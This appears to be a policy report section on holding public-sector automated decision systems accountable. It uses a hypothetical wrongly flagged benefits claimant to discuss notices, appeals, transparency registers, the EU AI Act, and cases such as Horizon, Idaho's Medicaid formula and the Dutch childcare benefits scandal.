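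The city finally ended the project to save money, and might have kept the chatbot running if its budget had been in better shape. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it would save around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A member of his transition team had seen the news reports and suggested the cut. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down, announced that its "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's website.

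The city has been slower to fix its monitoring. In August, New York State's comptroller found that the city still had no complete list of its AI tools and no formal process for the public to raise concerns, City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city also hadn't finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which must assess the city's tools and set up a complaints process, was due by June. When the audit came out, the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing further about the office's work.

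*NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the city proposed requiring companies that use automated customer service to say so and offer customers a person instead. The systems would also have to avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information. MyCity's chatbot would have failed that requirement, but the proposal applies to businesses.

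## Enabling citizens to find out, object and obtain correction

New York City's proposed rules for automated customer service would let customers ask for a person. That only helps people who know something has gone wrong, and a benefits claimant may not know. For example, the invented agency's system might flag a claimant, Tom Webb, because another Tom Webb's wages were attached to his record in the payroll data. If the agency pauses his payment and a busy caseworker upholds the flag, he loses his benefit because of wages he never earned.

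### From the flag to repayment

Six things must happen to resolve the mistake for Tom, and most of them depend on both the supplier and the agency.

| Step | What the agency has to do | What the supplier has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that AI was used | Say in the first letter that a computer system picked his claim | Send the time and software version with every flag |
| Getting usable reasons | Name the fact behind the flag, its source and its date | Identify the data that contributed most to the score |
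| Correcting the data | Fix the record at its source and score the claim again | Accept the correction and stop using the wrong data |
| Reaching a person | Answer the phone with staff who can restart a payment that day | Provide an override that works without the supplier's help |
| Appealing | Give him his file and prove the disputed facts | Release the logs and test results the tribunal needs |
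| Being repaid | Pay what it owes without asking for a new claim | Help find everyone else the fault affected |

The most useful sentence in the first letter is one that Tom can check. If the letter says that the agency has a record of wages from a certain bakery in March, he can reply that he has never worked there, but he has nothing to dispute if it says only that his claim had a high risk score. The agency can tell him about the wage record without revealing the threshold or how the system weighs each piece of data, so the letter wouldn't help anyone avoid detection.

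The agency needs to correct the error at its source as well as in the case file, because next month's payroll data would otherwise attach the same wages again. Rescoring the case after that would also show whether the wages were the only reason for the flag.

Repaying the missing benefit may still leave Tom worse off if his landlord charged him for late rent. The EU's new product liability rules don't cover such losses, so the agency should compensate him itself and specify in its contract with the supplier when the supplier has to contribute.

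### Public registers and personal notices

In Britain, Tom might have been able to read about the system before it flagged him. Central government departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing what a tool does and how it affects decisions. *Designing transparency for government AI* (2026), a post on the OECD's AI policy website, counts 125 published records. There were just over 70 in May 2025.

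The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the tools they had identified within the standard's scope. But this covers only tools identified by March 2025, so departments could be using newer tools without published records. It also leaves out arm's-length bodies, which carry out government work with some independence from ministers. The government encourages councils and police forces to take part but does not require it. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets organisations withhold information that could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. Information about a system that looks for benefit fraud could be withheld on all three grounds.

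Australia instead requires each agency to publish one statement covering all its use of AI. Almost 40% of the agencies required to publish missed the February 2025 deadline, according to InnovationAus's *Dozens of agencies miss major AI transparency deadline*. Later counts differ widely because researchers started from different lists. *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* (Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall, 2025) covers 224 agencies. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) excludes defence, intelligence and government companies, among others. ANU Cybernetics' online tracker, *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, checks the statements daily and covers 126 agencies, 11 of which it treats as exempt.

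| Count | Agencies | Statements found |
|---|---|---|
| Bello y Villarino and colleagues, October 2025 | 224 | 101 (45%), of which 29 were easy to find |
| Pan and colleagues, November 2025 | 173 | 101 (58%) |
| ANU Cybernetics, June 2026 | 115 | 112 (97%) |

The number of statements rose by only 11 between the first count and the last, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the shorter list. A university research centre's report, summarised in ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), found 30 bodies that had no statement and might be covered by the policy, but the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs it, considers them out of scope. Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* notes that the policy only encourages the agency that runs Australia's national disability insurance scheme to take part. That agency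 was looking for technology to predict how much support disabled people need.

Tom would learn little from the statements that do exist. Pan and colleagues found that the typical statement was about 500 words long and required college-level reading. All 101 mentioned compliance with regulations, but a quarter didn't mention effects on the public. Agencies that serve vulnerable people tended to promise that a human makes the final decision, without saying how the human checks the AI or how often they overrule it. The tax office's statement excludes analytics based on fixed rules, so a calculation like Robodebt's wouldn't have to appear in it. The researchers also used GPT-5 to grade the language, and it rated none of the statements as using simple enough words. That grading seems harsh, since it counted "assess" and "prepare" as bureaucratic.

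Nobody in government centrally checks Australian agencies' AI transparency statements. The Digital Transformation Agency, which lists links to them in *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, says it does not validate them. The agency's own statement, reproduced in ANU Cybernetics' *Digital Transformation Agency*, refers to an internal register for details of its AI uses.

British records are more useful because each describes a particular tool, which a journalist or claimants' organisation can start investigating. But Tom can't learn from any register that a system flagged him, so the benefits agency needs to both publish a record and write to everyone its system flags.

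### Two rights in the EU's AI Act

If the agency were in the EU, the AI Act would give Tom two rights. One, under Article 85, lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. Tom wouldn't have to show that he had suffered harm, and a claimants' organisation could complain instead. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 doesn't require it to rule on Tom's case, and it can't restore his benefit.

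The 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, make it harder to know where to complain. If one company developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office will usually supervise that company and can act on Article 85 complaints. A national authority still supervises an agency that only uses the system, so Tom might need to complain to both. The same amendments let equality bodies request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the supplier or the agency if necessary. If Tom suspects discrimination, an equality body could be a better place to start because it could find out how the system treated other people.

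*Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives Tom a right to an explanation from the agency. It covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system on the Act's list, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It can't refuse just because a caseworker made the final decision.

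But the explanation comes after the decision, and Article 86 gives Tom no right to see the logs, correct the data or have the decision changed. EU or national law can also make exceptions. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and data protection law already provides it for decisions made solely by automated means. Data protection law would therefore probably cover the agency's automatic pause, and Article 86 would cover the caseworker's later decision. A sensible agency would explain both in one letter.

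The amendments left the text of both articles unchanged, and both have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but Article 86 has little to apply to until the Act's high-risk rules start in December 2027. The Act's main list of breaches punishable by fines doesn't include Article 86, so the penalty for ignoring Tom's request would depend on national law.

### Idaho's secret formula

Disabled people in Idaho had to go to court to learn how the state had calculated their support. The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, concerned adults with developmental disabilities who received care at home through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2011 the state notified many of them by letter that it had cut their annual budgets, in some cases drastically, but did not explain why. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked for the formula behind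 the budgets, the state called it a trade secret.

The state had derived the formula statistically from past records and put it in a spreadsheet, and few people would call it AI. After a federal judge ordered the state to disclose the formula, experts could examine how the state had made it. Richard Eppink, the ACLU's lawyer, later said that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of errors and data that made no sense. The remaining records over-represented some parts of Idaho.

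In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable and the notices too uninformative to satisfy the constitutional right to due process, which includes a fair chance to contest a decision. The case covered about 4,000 people. An individual appeal could have raised one person's budget, but without access to the formula nobody could have shown that the same fault affected everyone.

The benefits agency should therefore reject any contract that lets the supplier refuse to tell a tribunal how a decision was made. A tribunal can protect genuine trade secrets by restricting who sees them. The claimant may also need help using what the agency discloses, since few people can find a statistical error in a spreadsheet alone.

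### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Subpostmasters, who run local post offices in Britain, often had to defend themselves against evidence from a computer system they couldn't inspect. The Post Office checked their accounts with Horizon, a Fujitsu system with faults that made money appear to be missing. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The rise from about eight a year to more than 50 should have made someone question whether subpostmasters had become so much less honest.

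Horizon was conventional accounting software, but it is relevant to AI because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that the system worked properly until Parliament repealed this rule in 2000. After the repeal, subpostmasters needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu had the technical records.

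In 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. Its consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI and accounting programs like Horizon. This would exclude text messages and social media posts, which appear in many trials. The ministry also worried that making prosecutors prove every device worked could slow cases down.

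In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed abolishing the presumption that computers work correctly and requiring prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their software was reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported requirements of this kind. By the next debate, on 10 March, peers expected the government to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases, but understood that the presumption would stay, according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Kidron asked how an accused person could show that a system had gone wrong without access to it.

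New procedural rules could require prosecutors to disclose a system's known faults, software version and error logs whenever a case depends mainly on its output. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a trial wouldn't be delayed just because the evidence included a text message. A benefits agency can accept the burden of proof without waiting for a change in the law. If a claimant says he never worked at a bakery, for example, the agency should have to prove that he did, because it has the payroll records.

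### What a small number of appeals means

Most people in Tom's position won't appeal. If caseworkers clear 60% of wrong flags, the agency wrongly penalises 1,960 people a year. Suppose 10% of them appeal and 70% of those win:

- 1,960 × 10% = 196 people appeal
- 196 × 70% = about 137 people win
- 137 ÷ 1,960 = about 7% of the wrong decisions corrected

The other 1,823 people remain penalised, including 59 who appealed and lost. A manager who saw 196 appeals from 100,000 claims might report that 99.8% of claimants had accepted their result. If the agency made its appeal form so confusing that only 5% appealed, it would receive 98 appeals and correct about 69 cases, so its figures would look better even though it had made just as many mistakes.

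A low number of appeals therefore doesn't show that there were few errors. To estimate the total number of errors, the agency needs the blind re-review of a random sample of decisions. It also can't assume that 70% of all its decisions against claimants are wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

Appeals are much better at revealing causes. Tom knows something about his claim that nobody at the agency knew, and he has explained it in writing. For each successful appeal, the agency should record which fact was wrong, where it came from and which software version was running. It should also compare results between groups of claimants. Three successful appeals with the same cause in one month should start an investigation, even if the total number of successful appeals is normal.

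### Reopening every similar case

Suppose Tom's appeal shows that the payroll data was matched by name without checking identity numbers. The agency first stops using those matches, then searches the logs for every flag that relied on one, back to the day the matching began. If it finds 300, and a check of identity numbers shows that 180 involved someone else's wages, the agency should correct all 180. At the 7% rate, appeals alone would have corrected about 13.

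The agency knows who these people are, so it shouldn't make them apply or hold them to the usual deadline for appeals. Some will have moved to another benefit or left the country, and some may have died, in which case the agency owes the money to their estates. The supplier should check whether its other customers have the same fault. If the agency has lost the records it needs to tell right decisions from wrong ones, it should give claimants the benefit of the doubt. This is another reason to keep logs for two years.

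Parliament did something similar for the subpostmasters in May 2024, when it passed a law that quashed the Horizon convictions in bulk and spared hundreds of people from bringing separate appeals. But the law didn't cover people convicted because of Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for them, told the Lords in March 2026 that there were fewer than 30 such cases and that the Post Office was opposing the first to reach the Court of Appeal. The woman convicted in one of the cases had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

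### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority received years of objections and warnings about its treatment of parents who claimed childcare benefit, but didn't reopen similar cases until the harm had become a national scandal. From about 2005 to 2019, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of these parents as fraudsters. A parent who couldn't prove they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves might have to repay the whole year's benefit, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, the parent could also lose the right to an ordinary repayment plan.

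AI contributed to part of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error. Its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found that they weren't told why those applications had scored highly. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Many other cases came from human-led investigations, in which officials stopped payments to everyone who used a particular childminding agency. The demand for full repayment also came from a human interpretation of the law. Removing the model would have prevented some of the harm, but probably not most of it.

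Several safeguards failed:

- *Reasons and files*: officials asked parents for more evidence without saying what was missing, and some parents later received heavily blacked-out files.
- *Internal legal advice*: in 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers didn't follow her advice, and her memo became public only in 2020.
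- *The ombudsman*: a 2017 report on 232 parents called for compensation, but the ombudsman couldn't order it.
- *The courts*: the Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted the demands for full repayment until October 2019.

The courts' failure is the most troubling because even parents who understood the system and appealed on time could lose. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month.

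Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. Nearly 70,000 people applied for compensation, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Each can receive at least €30,000, or more if their losses were greater. But they had to apply, and many waited years for a full assessment. The benefits agency could avoid repeating this by keeping records that let it find the affected people itself.

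### Taking part before launch

Claimants might have spotted Tom's problem before the system went live. People who share a name with a relative at the same address know how easily offices mix people up. The agency could learn about such problems by asking a panel of the public, or a standing council of claimants, to examine the system before approval.

*Successfully embedding AI in public services will require public oversight*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, proposes panels in which people, particularly those an AI tool could affect most, learn about the tool and discuss which risks are acceptable. Their conclusions become a label that officials can read alongside the technical tests. Nesta tried this in November 2024 in Antakya, Turkey, where people affected by an earthquake reviewed a tool that humanitarian organisations use to assess damage to buildings. Participants didn't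 need technical knowledge to give useful comments, and most supported using the tool in future. This is some evidence against the fear that the public will reject every AI tool. But Nesta is describing its own method, and it doesn't report that the panel changed the tool or anyone's decision to use it.

Officials can also ignore a council, as Amsterdam's did when its Participation Council opposed Smart Check.

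*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" to make such advice harder to ignore. The ledger would record each contribution, any change it led to, and a test that anyone could repeat on later versions. At the benefits agency, a panel member might warn about relatives who share a name. The agency would record the warning and create 50 test claims with similar names, which every new version would have to pass. If a version failed, an authorised community representative could ask the agency to pause the affected function. Contributors would also earn credits when their tests kept proving useful, which the agency could convert into payment.

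The proposal is largely untested. Mushkani checked that a computer could store and validate the records, but no public body has used the ledger in a live service. He also read the published documents of four urban planning projects that involved the public, one of which had collected more than 42,000 annotations of images. The documents for three projects gave partial information about which contributions led to which changes, and those for the fourth gave none. People may have influenced these projects in ways the documents don't mention, but the effects of participation should be easier to show in projects built around it than in a benefits agency.

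The main objection to participation is that it makes the people a system may harm do unpaid assurance work. Claimants would test letters and report faults, which staff and suppliers are paid to do. Only one of Mushkani's four projects stated its terms of payment. His credits address this, but he acknowledges that people might submit poor tests to earn more credits, and that recording contributions could expose participants to surveillance. Paying by the hour would be simpler. Twelve claimants attending six four-hour sessions would work 288 hours, about as many as the agency spends reviewing flags in seven and a half days.

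Even if the agency pays panel members, it may use their approval to excuse poor testing. The panel should concentrate on what claimants know better than officials, such as which letters people won't understand and what happens to a household when its payment stops. Statisticians should still measure the false positive rate. The panel also needs some power, such as the modest one of delaying the launch until the accountable official has answered its objections in writing. There is little evidence so far that panels change decisions, so the agency should publish the objections and what it did about each one. It also has to make sure the fee doesn't reduce any member's benefit or cause the system to flag them for undeclared income.
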